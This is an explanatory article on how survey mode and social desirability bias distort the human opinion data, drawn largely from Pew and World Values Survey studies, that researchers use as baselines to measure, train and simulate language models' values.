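# How survey mode and social desirability distort the human baselines used to align AI values

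## How survey answers became a yardstick for AI values

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral, religious and political questions, and researchers want to know whose views those answers resemble. One common method is to give the model questions from an existing survey and compare its answers with those of the human respondents. The resulting alignment score measures how close the two sets of answers are. The human baseline is the share of respondents who chose each option. Those shares depend partly on the survey mode, meaning whether respondents talk to an interviewer (face to face or by phone) or fill in a form alone (on the web or on paper).

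Americans report different levels of churchgoing by phone than on the web or on paper. In 2023 and 2024, Pew Research Center asked 36,908 adults how often they attend religious services in person, apart from weddings and funerals. Nearly all of them answered on the web or on paper. Pew's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Topline* (2025) reports that 49% seldom or never attend. During the same period, Pew asked 1,519 other people the same question by phone. This was a bridge study, which runs a survey in the old mode alongside the new one to measure how much the results differ. Pew's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Bridge Study Topline* (2025) reports that the "seldom or never" share was nine points lower by phone, or about 40%. Either figure could serve as the baseline for what Americans say about their churchgoing, and a model that reproduces one misses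 the other by nine points.

### From questionnaire to score

The method dates from two 2023 papers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions that Pew had put to its American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults who mostly answer online. It compared nine models with the US public and with 60 demographic groups within it. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. This set holds 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has studied beliefs and values around the world since 1981. Later tests follow the same steps, with variations that matter a good deal.

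Testers first have to choose questions, and many survey items make little sense when the respondent is a machine. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, therefore dropped items that call for actual experience from the latest WVS wave, which left 144 opinion questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, cut questions about income and health and reworded others, for instance from "your life" to "human life", so that models would refuse less often. A filter like this would probably remove the attendance question when a model answers for itself. The question is relevant again when the model has to play or predict a person, and questions about religious belief and sexual morality are regular items in these tests in either case.

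The prompt then determines whose answer the model is supposed to give. The tester can ask the bare question and treat the reply as the model's own. The tester can also assign a persona, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they told the model to pretend to be a Democrat, for example, or put a short biography before the question. A third option is to have the model predict other people's answers, as Durmus and colleagues did when they asked how someone from a named country would respond. The choice can change the result greatly. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, Durmus and colleagues' model assigned a probability of 0.8% to "morally unacceptable" when asked the bare question and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. About 31% of actual Russian respondents chose that answer.

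Current models' answers still depend on how the prompt is framed. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, in 13 language-country pairings. For three of the four models, third-person forecasting moved answers towards the human ones most reliably, while role-play was weaker or less stable. The gains were concentrated in questions about religiosity, gender roles and work-related material values. People's answers about religiosity also vary with survey mode, but Durmus and colleagues' forecasting prompt names only a country and no setting, so it doesn't specify whether the model should predict what people tell an interviewer or what they tick on a form.

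The tester must then convert the model's output into a distribution over the answer options. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or letter, and the 2023 papers took the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on and rescaled them to add up to one. Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, and the probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so Liu and colleagues had the models write out the percentages themselves. Libovický sampled many separate conversations and treated each as one respondent. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from US answers was 0.022 with this sampling and 0.188 when it took the most likely word at each step. Between human populations, the same measure ranged from 0.009 (the US and the UK) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran), so changing how the model chose its words shifted its result by more than the difference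 between Germany and Iran.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the answers of five leading models by more than the typical difference between countries. Answers from both people and models therefore depend on how the question is asked.

The last step is the score itself. Write p for the human shares, q for the model's shares and N for the number of options. Durmus and colleagues used one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q). *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020), a study of a different language task, spells out the distance, and the score follows from it:

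Jensen-Shannon score = 1 − √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: KL(p‖m) adds up pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) over the options. With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical shares). Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least amount of moving it takes to turn one distribution into the other when the options stand in a row one step apart:

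Wasserstein score = 1 − WD(p, q) / (N − 1)

Dividing by N − 1, the longest possible move, keeps this score between 0 and 1 as well. The example below uses the attendance question. The figures in its phone column are the main survey's shares plus the published differences, so each may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Attends services | Web or paper | Phone | Average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
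| Weekly or more | 25% | 28% | 26.5% |
| Monthly or a few times a year | 26% | 32% | 29% |
| Seldom or never | 49% | 40% | 44.5% |

Suppose a model returns exactly the web-and-paper shares. Against the web-and-paper baseline, it gets a perfect 1 on both scores. Against the phone baseline, each KL term is about 0.006, the square root of their average is 0.078, and the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.92. For the Wasserstein score, nine percentage points must move from "seldom or never" to the middle option, and three from the middle option to "weekly or more". The total is 0.12, which is divided by two to give 0.06, so the score is 0.94.

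The Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein scores differ on questions where the order of the answers matters. If every person said "weekly or more", a model that always chose the middle option and one that always chose "seldom or never" would both get a Jensen-Shannon score of 0. The Wasserstein score would be 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein score for this reason. Some recent papers report the divergence itself, where lower is better. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance as its main measures. Numbers from different papers are therefore often on different scales.

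A published score is normally an average over all the questions. Using the Wasserstein version, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the highest average across countries of the models they tested, 0.8621. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.7855 for Egypt to 0.8972 for the United States. A loss of 0.06 on one question is about half that gap, but it lowers an average over 144 questions by only about 0.0004. The effect is larger if many questions are off in the same direction.

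### Three jobs for the same data

So far, the human answers have been used to measure models. Santurkar and colleagues, who invented the method, described OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", since matching the US public exactly may not be desirable. When the answers are used this way, a mode effect changes a model's reported score but not the model itself.

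Other researchers use survey answers as a training target. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduces SubPOP, a collection of survey results 6.5 times larger than earlier ones, and trains models to predict how subgroups of the population answer. Training cut the Wasserstein distance to the human distributions by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternative methods. *AlignSurvey* (2025) combines a benchmark for social surveys with training data for the same tasks, and its trained models gained 10 to 20% on demographic alignment and on predicting people's stances. Models trained this way learn any distortion in the survey answers. If the training and test data come from the same survey mode, learning that distortion also raises the model's score.

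The remaining use treats survey answers as the truth that simulated people should reproduce. In silicon sampling, a language model is given demographic profiles and answers in place of survey respondents, usually to save the cost of asking real ones. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, replaced the demographic profile with a description of a person's values. They turned real WVS respondents' answers to a set of core items into sentences, had the model answer other WVS questions as each person, and averaged the results over many such people. Errors fell for most combinations of model and country, and fell most in countries that the models otherwise represent poorly, such as Ghana. The simulated answers still varied too little, so the researchers widened their spread to match that of the human answers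 while keeping the average fixed. WVS answers thus supply the personas, the calibration and the test. If respondents adjusted their answers for an interviewer, all three contain that distortion, and a low error would not reveal it.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) starts from the premise that simulated answers to sensitive questions often diverge from real survey data because the model leans towards what is socially acceptable. It tests whether neutral or third-person wording in prompts brings the simulated answers closer to the human ones. Using survey answers as a yardstick in this way assumes that they are candid. If they lean the same way, a closer match reproduces their bias. The concept of social desirability also does not carry over neatly from people to models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) had human respondents and eleven models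 rate people from short descriptions that varied one attribute at a time. Human respondents are less guarded with this format than with direct questions. The study warns against expecting the same effect in models, where social desirability showed most strongly after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

### What a gap between two modes contains

Phone and web surveys can produce different figures for more than one reason. Survey researchers call one of these a mode effect, or measurement effect, which is the change in a person's answer caused by the mode alone. Answering a question once can affect how someone answers it again, so the cleanest evidence comes from assigning people to modes at random. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* did this in 2014 with 3,003 members of the American Trends Panel. On the web, 43% said they seldom or never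 attend religious services, compared with 36% by phone. Because assignment was random, the difference comes mostly from the mode.

A selection effect is a difference between survey modes that arises because different people respond to each. Pew Research Center (2021) found that 32% of its online panel had no religious affiliation, against 28% in a survey that offered a choice between web and paper. The online panel probably had too few people who prefer not to take surveys online, a group that tends to be more religious. The pressure of talking to an interviewer cannot explain the gap, because neither survey used one.

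The nine-point gap in the 2023-24 bridge study may reflect both who responded and how they answered, because the phone respondents were a separate sample. For example, the share of people living alone was seven points higher among them. Pew Research Center attributes that difference to who still takes part in phone surveys, since people have little reason to misreport their household size to an interviewer.

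Measurement effects have several causes. People on the phone may favour the last option they heard, for instance. Another cause is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of instead of those one would give unobserved. For example, the share who called a growing immigrant population a change for the worse was 15 points lower by phone than in the main survey. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* suggests that some people avoid voicing a negative opinion of immigrants to another person. Not all of them switched to a friendlier answer, as the share giving no answer was six points higher by phone.

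The distinction matters in practice when building a human baseline. Pollsters correct for selection by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily until the sample matches the population on known traits. Benchmarks such as OpinionQA use those weights. When Pew Research Center weighted its online panel by religious affiliation, the share without a religion became consistent with the other surveys, but reported religious attendance barely changed and stayed well below what people reported by phone.

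## Why people answer an interviewer differently

Weighting barely changed Pew's attendance figures, which suggests that much of the gap between phone and web arises while people are answering. Survey researchers commonly divide answering into four steps, using a scheme Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski published in 1988. An interviewer can change the outcome at every step, as the respondent works out what the question means, retrieves relevant memories and beliefs, forms a judgement from them, and selects a response.

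Respondents asked about attending religious services first have to decide what counts, such as a christening or a service they watched online. On a web form they have only the text to guide them. Doušak (2017) argues in *Survey Mode as a Moderator of Context Effects* that when an interviewer asks the question, the ordinary rules of conversation apply. People assume that the other speaker wants a relevant and informative reply, so they listen to the tone of voice as well as the words for clues to what that speaker wants to know.

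Recall depends partly on earlier questions, which bring some memories and beliefs to mind more readily than others. In an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that Doušak describes, question order alone changed support for one kind of legal abortion by 13 percentage points. The respondent then has to make a judgement. Few people count the services they attend, so most estimate, and someone who thinks of themselves as a regular churchgoer may turn "I usually go" into "weekly".

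Finally, the respondent picks an option, and can still change it before speaking. Much of social desirability bias comes from this editing. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of reporting errors on subjects such as drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour, concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of the interviewer, or trouble with anyone else who might learn what they said.

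Stocké, in *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability*, tested the idea that respondents edit their answers only when three conditions hold together: they want approval, see one answer as clearly more acceptable than the others, and lack privacy. The results of his first study, on racial attitudes, fitted that prediction. If he is right, an interviewer should distort answers to some questions but not others, even within one interview.

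### Impression management and self-deception

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus separated two kinds of socially desirable answer. In impression management, people shape their answers to influence what someone else thinks of them. In self-deception, they give an inflated account of themselves that they believe. His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 20 statements for each. Respondents rate every statement from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true), and only answers at the far end of the scale earn a point. The self-deception statements test for signs such as excessive confidence in one's memory or claims to be familiar with things that do not exist.

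Privacy should reduce impression management because it takes away the audience. A man who knows that he goes to church twice a year might say "monthly" to a friendly interviewer on the phone, but he has little to gain from giving the same answer on a web form. Self-deception happens earlier, during recall and judgement. Someone who sincerely remembers going every month will report that in any mode. A comparison between interviews and web forms can therefore detect only impression management, and the web answers may still be too flattering.

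Social desirability scales are meant to measure how much people flatter themselves, but scores also correlate with agreeableness and conscientiousness. A high scorer may therefore be flattering themselves or may really be considerate and careful. Using the scores to correct answers would remove some of the real difference between people along with the bias.

### What respondents infer from the interviewer

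Respondents usually know almost nothing about the person asking the questions, so they guess at that person's views from what they can see and hear. *Religiosity-of-Interviewer Effects* (Blaydes and Gillum, 2013) compared the answers that about 1,200 women in Greater Cairo gave to interviewers with and without the Islamic headscarf. Muslim women described themselves as more religious when the interviewer was veiled, while women from Egypt's Coptic Christian minority described themselves as less observant of their own religion. Blaydes and Gillum suggest that Muslims can benefit socially and economically from a reputation for piety, and that Christians avoided appearing at odds with the majority. The effects were largest among younger, poorer and less educated women. A survey that used only veiled interviewers would therefore exaggerate the difference in religiosity between Muslims and Christians.

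An interviewer's dress can change how people answer questions about religion, especially if they are religious themselves. *Does Interviewer Religious Dress Affect Survey Responses?* (Benstead, 2014) used a nationally representative survey of 800 Moroccans from 2007 and found that the interviewer's dress affected answers to four of six religiously sensitive questions. Religious respondents gave more religious answers to interviewers in hijab and less religious ones to interviewers who looked secular, whom they may have associated with the secular state.

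The effect of dress also depended on the interviewer's gender and the topic. Good Authority's *How the Hijab Affects Survey Research* (2010) quotes an earlier paper by Benstead, in which both men and women expressed less progressive views on gender equality in public life to women in hijab than to any other interviewers. On equality in family law, men gave more liberal answers to women without hijab, whereas women gave more liberal answers to female interviewers whatever they wore.

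The clearest numbers on the effect of an interviewer's gender come from Africa. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* (Sundström and Stockemer, 2022) analysed almost 54,000 face-to-face Afrobarometer interviews from 36 countries in 2014 and 2015. Interviewers read out two statements and asked which was closer to the respondent's view. The first was that men make better political leaders and should be elected rather than women, and the second was that women should have the same chance of being elected. Interviewers travelled in mixed teams and alternated between male and female respondents, so the men and women on a team should have met similar people. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed or agreed very strongly with the first statement.

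| Respondents | Male interviewer | Female interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.8% | 28.0% | 14.8 points |
| Women | 33.3% | 22.0% | 11.3 points |

After controlling for country and for respondents' education, religion and urban or rural residence, men were still about 10 points more likely to support equal chances very strongly when a woman interviewed them, and women about 8 points more likely. Education reduced the effect but did not remove it. Interviewer gender made no difference to answers about trust in the president or the state of the economy. That fits Stocké's conditions, since respondents have little reason to expect men and women to favour different answers to either question.

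Such effects can make countries appear to differ when they do not. Men conducted 27% of the interviews in South Africa and 75% in Cameroon. If the average effect in the table applied equally in both countries and their populations held identical views, Cameroonians would still appear about six points more inclined to prefer male leaders. The World Values Survey includes a similar statement about men as political leaders, but according to Sundström and Stockemer, it has never systematically recorded the interviewer's gender, so its users cannot adjust for it.

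Results elsewhere are less consistent. In *Interviewer gender and gender attitudes*, a nationally representative telephone survey in the United States, Kane and Macaulay (1993) found that the interviewer's gender had no significant effect on answers to many questions. Where it did have an effect, both men and women tended to express more egalitarian views, or to criticise existing inequality more, when the interviewer was female. The effect appeared in men's answers about inequality at work and in women's answers about policy, collective action and the interests of women as a group.

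*Does matching interviewer and respondent gender improve data quality* found no significant difference between the social attitudes that men in India reported to male and female interviewers by phone. It suggests that men have less reason to hide their views where patriarchal attitudes are widespread and accepted. That may be part of the explanation, but the African surveys found large effects in many countries where women's rights are also far from secure. An interviewer's gender may also affect answers less by phone than in person.

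These comparisons do not show which interviewer heard the candid answer, so we cannot assume that either men's or women's interviews are unbiased. A man may conceal his preference for male leaders from a woman or exaggerate it to another man, and Sundström and Stockemer allow for both.

An interviewer's familiarity could matter as well as their appearance. In *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, Baseler and Chen (2026) randomly assigned roughly 900 small business owners in Uganda to either an interviewer who had surveyed them before or a new one, and separately to a phone or in-person interview. Across a wide range of outcomes, neither familiarity nor survey mode made much difference to the average answer or to how much answers varied, but the frequency of socially desirable answers did change significantly. This qualifies the results above, since interviewers can strongly influence answers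 about sensitive opinions while having little effect on most of a questionnaire.

### Who else is listening

In a home interview, people other than the interviewer may hear the answers. Afrobarometer interviewers recorded that nobody else was present in 66% of interviews, only the respondent's spouse in 7%, and children, neighbours or other people in the rest. Men were least supportive of women's leadership when alone with a male interviewer. Their odds of giving a more egalitarian answer were twice as high when they were alone with a female interviewer. With the wife present, a female interviewer raised those odds by a factor of only about 1.6, mainly because men then gave more egalitarian answers to male interviewers too.

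Women responded to the interviewer's gender whether or not their husbands were present. The evidence on spouses is weaker than the evidence on interviewers because the presence of a spouse was not randomly assigned. Couples who sit through an interview together may already differ from other couples.

Completing a survey without an interviewer is only a rough proxy for privacy. A husband can read a web survey over his wife's shoulder, while an interviewer who asks to speak to her alone may give her more privacy.

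### Differences that have nothing to do with approval

Some answers change with the survey mode for reasons unrelated to social desirability. Doušak describes a case from Dillman and Christian in which a survey moved from phone to web and found significantly more divorced and widowed people and fewer single ones. On the phone, interviewers had asked for marital status without listing the options, and many divorced or widowed people truthfully said that they were single. The web form listed every option, and having interviewers read out the list was an easy fix.

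When an interviewer reads out a list of options, listeners cannot look back at it, so they choose the last options more often because those are freshest in memory. Researchers call this a recency effect. People who read the list themselves start at the top and may settle for the first option that seems good enough. Recency is unlikely to explain the attendance gap. If interviewers read the options from most to least frequent, recency should push phone respondents towards "never", but Pew found that fewer people chose it by phone.

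Reading may also help people answer rating scales. Schaeffer and Presser note in *The Science of Asking Questions* that seeing the questions may make it easier to use the full range of a scale and weaken the influence of question order. The World Values Survey asks people to rate acts such as divorce and abortion on a ten-point scale from never to always justifiable. Someone who only hears that question may remember the two labelled ends and choose one, even if their moral conviction is no stronger than that of a reader who ticks a 3. Face-to-face interviewers can narrow the difference by showing people the scale on a card.

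Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers have explained it both as a personality trait and as a product of the situation. To the extent that it comes from politeness, it should be stronger when an interviewer reads the statement aloud. Afrobarometer's leadership question largely avoids the problem because respondents choose between two opposing statements.

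Interviewers can also accept answers they didn't offer. In the Afrobarometer interviews, 1.5% of respondents volunteered that they agreed with neither statement, and the interviewers recorded that. On a web form without that option, those people have to pick a side or skip the question. Survey researchers call it item nonresponse when someone says "don't know", refuses to answer or skips a single question. Its rate can vary with the mode, as it did on Pew's immigration question.

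Suppose that 45% of people approve of something, 35% disapprove and 20% tell an interviewer that they don't know. If a researcher drops the last group and rescales the rest, approval is 56%. If a web form instead offers only "approve" and "disapprove", and 5 of those 20 points go to "approve" and 15 to "disapprove", approval is 50%. The two baselines differ by six points even though nobody changed their opinion or tried to please anyone.

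### The approved answer is not always the same

These results rule out a simple correction, such as making every interview-based baseline a little less religious, because people can face opposite pressures on the same question, even within one country. An interviewer made Muslims in Cairo sound more devout and Copts less devout, and some religious Moroccans played down their piety to people who looked secular. In surveys of sexual behaviour, men tend to overstate their number of partners and women tend to understate theirs.

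An interviewer's gender can shift answers to different questions in directions that seem inconsistent. *Gender-of-Interviewer Effects on Support for Women’s Rights and Democracy in Africa* (2025) analysed later Afrobarometer interviews from 34 countries. When the interviewer was a man, respondents gave less egalitarian answers about women's rights to land and jobs but expressed more support for democracy. Their odds of giving a more pro-democratic answer were 1.38 times as high as with a female interviewer. One proposed explanation is that respondents expect men to care more about political competition, but this is a guess. Whatever the reason, replacing male interviewers with female ones would make the same population appear more supportive of women's rights and less supportive of democracy.

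In nearly 40% of those interviews, respondents believed that the interviewer represented the state. Earlier research had linked this belief to weaker support for democracy and stronger support for the ruling party, possibly because people feared repercussions. Fear, like the desire to be liked, leads people to edit their answers, and here it counteracts the effect of a male interviewer.

The safe answer also changes over time. *How Does Age Shape Social Interactions* used the European Social Survey to measure the gap between young and old people's gender attitudes in each country and year. Respondents appear to draw on that gap when they guess an interviewer's views from the interviewer's age, so age is a stronger hint where the generations disagree more. The distortion can therefore grow, shrink or change direction over decades, even if a survey keeps the same wording and mode.

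### What interviewers cost in precision

Interviewers also make survey results less precise. People who share an interviewer tend to give slightly similar answers, so each additional interview by the same person adds less information than an independent one would. Let n be the number of respondents, m the number of interviews per interviewer, and σ² the variance of individual answers. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between the answers of two people who had the same interviewer. The variance of the average answer is then

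(σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that n independent answers would have. The second is the design effect, which contains m − 1 because each respondent shares an interviewer with m − 1 others. If each interviewer conducts 25 interviews and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so 1,000 interviews carry as much information as about 455 independent answers (1,000 / 2.2).

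| Interviews per interviewer | ρ | Design effect | Independent answers equivalent to 1,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 806 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 455 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 168 |

For an opinion that half the population holds, the usual margin of error with 1,000 independent answers is about 3.1 percentage points. A design effect of 2.2 raises it to 4.6.

Part of the correlation comes from what interviewers believe. *Do I Look and Sound Religious?* found that interviewers' religious attitudes influenced the attitudes respondents reported, separately from any effect of wearing a veil. For several questions, interviewers' attitudes accounted for a substantial part of the variation in answers between interviewers. Another part of the correlation may come from geography, because each interviewer in a face-to-face survey often works in only a few places, and neighbours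 tend to resemble one another. To separate the two effects, researchers have to send different interviewers to similar people in the same area.

Respondents can hold back the truth even when ρ is low. If 40 interviewers all made people equally reluctant to admit that they never go to church, answers would differ little between interviewers and ρ could be near zero. Spreading the work over more interviewers reduces m and makes the average more precise, but it does not reduce the shared distortion.

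## What phone, face-to-face and web comparisons show on religion and morality

If every interviewer makes people equally reluctant to admit something, researchers can detect the distortion only by having similar people answer the same question alone. Pew Research Center's 2023-24 bridge study allows that comparison for dozens of questions, using 1,519 phone interviews alongside the much larger main survey. The gaps on immigration and churchgoing described earlier are among the largest, and on many other questions the two surveys produced nearly the same results.

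### How Pew ran the two surveys

For the main survey, Pew mailed invitations to a random sample of home addresses. The response rate was 20%, and 60% of respondents answered online, 37% on paper and 3% by phone. For the bridge study, interviewers dialled random numbers up to five times each, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing results across Religious Landscape Studies*. The response rate was 7.0% for cellphones, which supplied 1,357 of the interviews, and 1.9% for landlines. The phone questionnaire was shorter, mainly because Pew left out questions it had not asked in earlier studies, but the median interview still took 33 minutes.

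A gap between the surveys can therefore come from the interviewer, a different mix of respondents or a change in the preceding questions. The mix clearly differed in some respects. The share who were married was 11 points lower by phone, and few people have a reason to hide a marriage. The main survey's figure is also in line with Census Bureau estimates. The phone survey's margin of error is 3.3 points, so a three-point gap on a single question may be due to chance.

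### Green, yellow and red questions

Pew needed the comparison because its 2007 and 2014 Religious Landscape Studies had relied entirely on phone interviews. Before it could report how American religion had changed since then, it had to work out which changes might come from the new survey mode. Its researchers looked at the gap on each question, took account of earlier work on mode effects, and sorted the questions into three classes:

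- Green questions are safe to compare with the earlier studies. They cover current and childhood religion, frequency of prayer, general happiness and views on women in the workforce, among other things.
- Yellow questions allow cautious comparison, often because one answer is stable across modes and another is not. Homosexuality, same-sex marriage, abortion, the importance of religion, and belief in God, heaven and hell are all yellow.
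- Red questions do not allow comparison. They include attendance at services, reading scripture, immigration, party affiliation and whether there are absolute standards of right and wrong.

The colours are a guide to trends, but only a rough guide to the size of the mode effect. Household income is red because Pew did not adjust it for inflation. The question on the size of government is red partly because, in the new survey, it came straight after one about help for people in need, which may have influenced the answers. Sexual orientation is red because the answer options changed, although the two surveys differed by no more than one point on any of them. Prayer is green despite gaps of three and four points, because an earlier comparison found almost no gap.

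### Moral questions and attitudes to groups

The table lists the figure from Pew Research Center's main survey first and the phone figure second. Each phone figure is the main survey's share plus the gap found in Pew's bridge study, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Question | Answers (main survey → phone) | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growing immigrant population | Change for the better: 35% → 40%; change for the worse: 38% → 23%; not much difference: 26% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
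| Homosexuality | Society should accept it: 67% → 67%; should discourage it: 30% → 23% | 3% → 10% |
| Same-sex marriage | Favour: 67% → 67%; oppose: 32% → 27% | 2% → 8% |
| Abortion in all or most cases | Legal: 64% → 66%; illegal: 35% → 29% | 1% → 6% |
| Right and wrong | Clear and absolute standards: 44% → 34%; depends on the situation: 55% → 64% | 1% → 2% |

On homosexuality and same-sex marriage, the share giving the liberal answer is the same in both surveys. The share giving the conservative answer is lower by phone, and the share giving no answer is higher by about the same amount. This is partly because phone respondents could volunteer that they didn't know, while the web and paper forms had no such option.

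If indecision were the whole explanation, though, we might expect both answers to lose support by phone. Both did on a question about whether stricter environmental laws are worth the cost, falling by two and three points while the share giving no answer rose by six. On homosexuality, only the disapproving answer lost support. Some people who disapprove may prefer to say nothing to a stranger, or undecided people may lean towards disapproval when they have to choose on a form. We can't tell which from the totals, because nobody answered in both modes.

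Immigration is different. The share answering "change for the worse" was 15 points lower in one survey than in the other, and missing answers account for only six of those points. The other nine are in "change for the better" and "hasn't made much difference". On a neighbouring question about women in the workforce, the results were nearly the same in both surveys, with about 73% calling it a change for the better and 9% a change for the worse.

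Dropping the missing answers and rescaling the rest, as in the earlier example, can create a gap between two baselines even when support is identical. Acceptance of homosexuality was 67% in both surveys, but rescaling raises it to 69% in the main survey (67 / 97) and 74% by phone (67 / 90). For belief in heaven, rescaling reverses the gap. The share saying "yes" rises from 65% to 71% by phone, but only from 67% to 68% in the main survey.

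Mixing modes can also hide real change. In 2014, when Pew asked by phone, 31% said that society should discourage homosexuality. Nine years later, the main survey found 30%, which suggests almost no change, but the share among people asked by phone had fallen to about 23%. For this reason, Pew warns readers not to compare the "discouraged" shares. It considers the "accepted" shares comparable, and those rose from 62% to 67%.

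The ten-point gap on absolute standards is harder to explain, because belief in them was less common by phone even though it might seem the more devout answer. People may worry about sounding judgemental, or the order of the answers may have affected their choices. Pew's published wording mentions shuffling the options on several other questions but not on this one, where "depends on the situation" came second. A recency effect could have raised that answer's share by phone. But the effect can't be strong across the whole survey, because "discouraged by society" also came second and was less common by phone.

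### Religious practice, belief and identity

The gaps on religion depend heavily on the question's topic. In the table, the difference is the phone share minus the main survey's share.

| Answer | Main survey | Phone | Difference | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no religion | 29% | 28% | −1 | Green |
| Prays at least daily | 44% | 47% | +3 | Green |
| Belongs to a congregation | 37% | 39% | +2 | Yellow |
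| Religion is very important | 38% | 44% | +6 | Yellow |
| Believes in God or a universal spirit | 83% | 85% | +2 | Yellow |
| Does not believe in God | 16% | 12% | −4 | Yellow |
| Believes in hell | 55% | 53% | −2 | Yellow |
| Does not believe in hell | 41% | 36% | −5 | Yellow |
| Reads scripture at least weekly | 22% | 29% | +7 | Red |
| Feels spiritual peace at least weekly | 40% | 51% | +11 | Red |
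| Feels strong gratitude at least weekly | 62% | 74% | +12 | Red |

Religious identity barely differs between the surveys, except that the Catholic share is four points lower by phone. The results for belief resemble those for homosexuality, with nearly the same share affirming a belief in both surveys and a lower share denying it by phone. Questions about frequency tend to produce larger gaps. Someone can count as a Christian without ever going to church, so a question about religious identity leaves less room for exaggeration than one about how often they practice.

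The largest gap in the study was in the share of parents who said they pray or read scripture with their children, which was 22 points higher by phone. The share who said they send their children to Sunday school or a similar programme was 13 points higher. Both questions touch on being a good parent as well as being religious, which may give people two reasons to say yes. Only parents of children under 18 answered them, so the phone figures come from a fraction of the 1,519 interviews and are less precise than those for other questions.

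Social desirability is a less obvious explanation for the differences on questions about inner experience. Phone respondents were nine points more likely than web respondents to say they feel wonder about the universe at least weekly, and the gap was the same for thinking about the meaning of life at least weekly. It isn't clear that anyone would be embarrassed to report doing either less often. Format may have mattered, because web respondents saw the questions about peace, wonder and gratitude together on one page and could compare their answers.

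The six-point gap on the importance of religion may also have more than one cause. According to Pew Research Center, the share saying "very important" was lower in the main survey than in its other recent surveys, possibly because the question came after many others about religion and spirituality. People who have just reported that they seldom attend services may be less likely to call religion very important.

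### What random assignment adds

In a 2014 experiment, published in 2015, Pew randomly assigned people to survey modes, which makes it much less likely that gaps in their answers reflect differences in who took part. The experiment covered 60 questions typical of Pew's surveys, on topics including politics, health, neighbours and religion. The mean gap between modes was 5.5 percentage points, the median was 5, and the largest was 18.

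Those averages somewhat overstate the typical effect. For each question, Pew Research Center compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the largest gap, whichever differed more. Random variation also raises any average that ignores the direction of the gaps. With about 1,500 people in each group and opinion evenly split, chance alone would produce a typical gap of around 1.5 points. On 28 of the 60 questions, the gap was smaller than five points, and most of these small gaps were not statistically significant.

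Most of the religious questions belong to that group. People were equally likely to report having no religion on the web and by phone, and Pew found no significant difference in the share who called religion very important or thought that belief in God is necessary for morality. Attendance was the exception, but only at the lower end. Weekly attendance was almost the same (31% on the web, 32% by phone), while "seldom or never" showed the seven-point gap described earlier. People seem to have avoided saying that they hardly ever go, without claiming to go every week.

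Men accounted for nearly all of that difference. Half of men said on the web that they seldom or never attend, compared with 36% by phone, while the figures for women were 37% and 36%. The 13-point gap between men and women on the web therefore disappears by phone. A researcher comparing a model's "male" and "female" personas with survey data would expect them to differ if the data came from the web, but not if it came from phone interviews.

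Among people without a religion, 60% said on the web that they never attend religious services, compared with 49% by phone. This is a little surprising, since the phone respondents had already told the interviewer that they had no religion. They may see attendance as a sign of respectability or family loyalty. Among people who belong to a religion, the differences between web and phone were comparatively small.

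The experiment found larger gaps on attitudes to social groups. By phone, 62% said that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination, against 48% on the web. This gap was about the same among people who think society should accept homosexuality and those who think society should discourage it. For discrimination against Hispanics, the figures were 54% by phone and 42% on the web, and for discrimination against Black people, 54% and 44%. Answers about discrimination against women did not differ significantly.

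The overall figure for discrimination against Black people combines two opposite effects. Among white respondents, 50% said by phone that Black people face a lot of discrimination, and 37% said so on the web. Among Black respondents, the share was 71% by phone and 86% on the web. Pew suggests that Black respondents may have toned down their views on the phone to keep the conversation comfortable. The gap between Black and white respondents was 21 points by phone and 49 points on the web.

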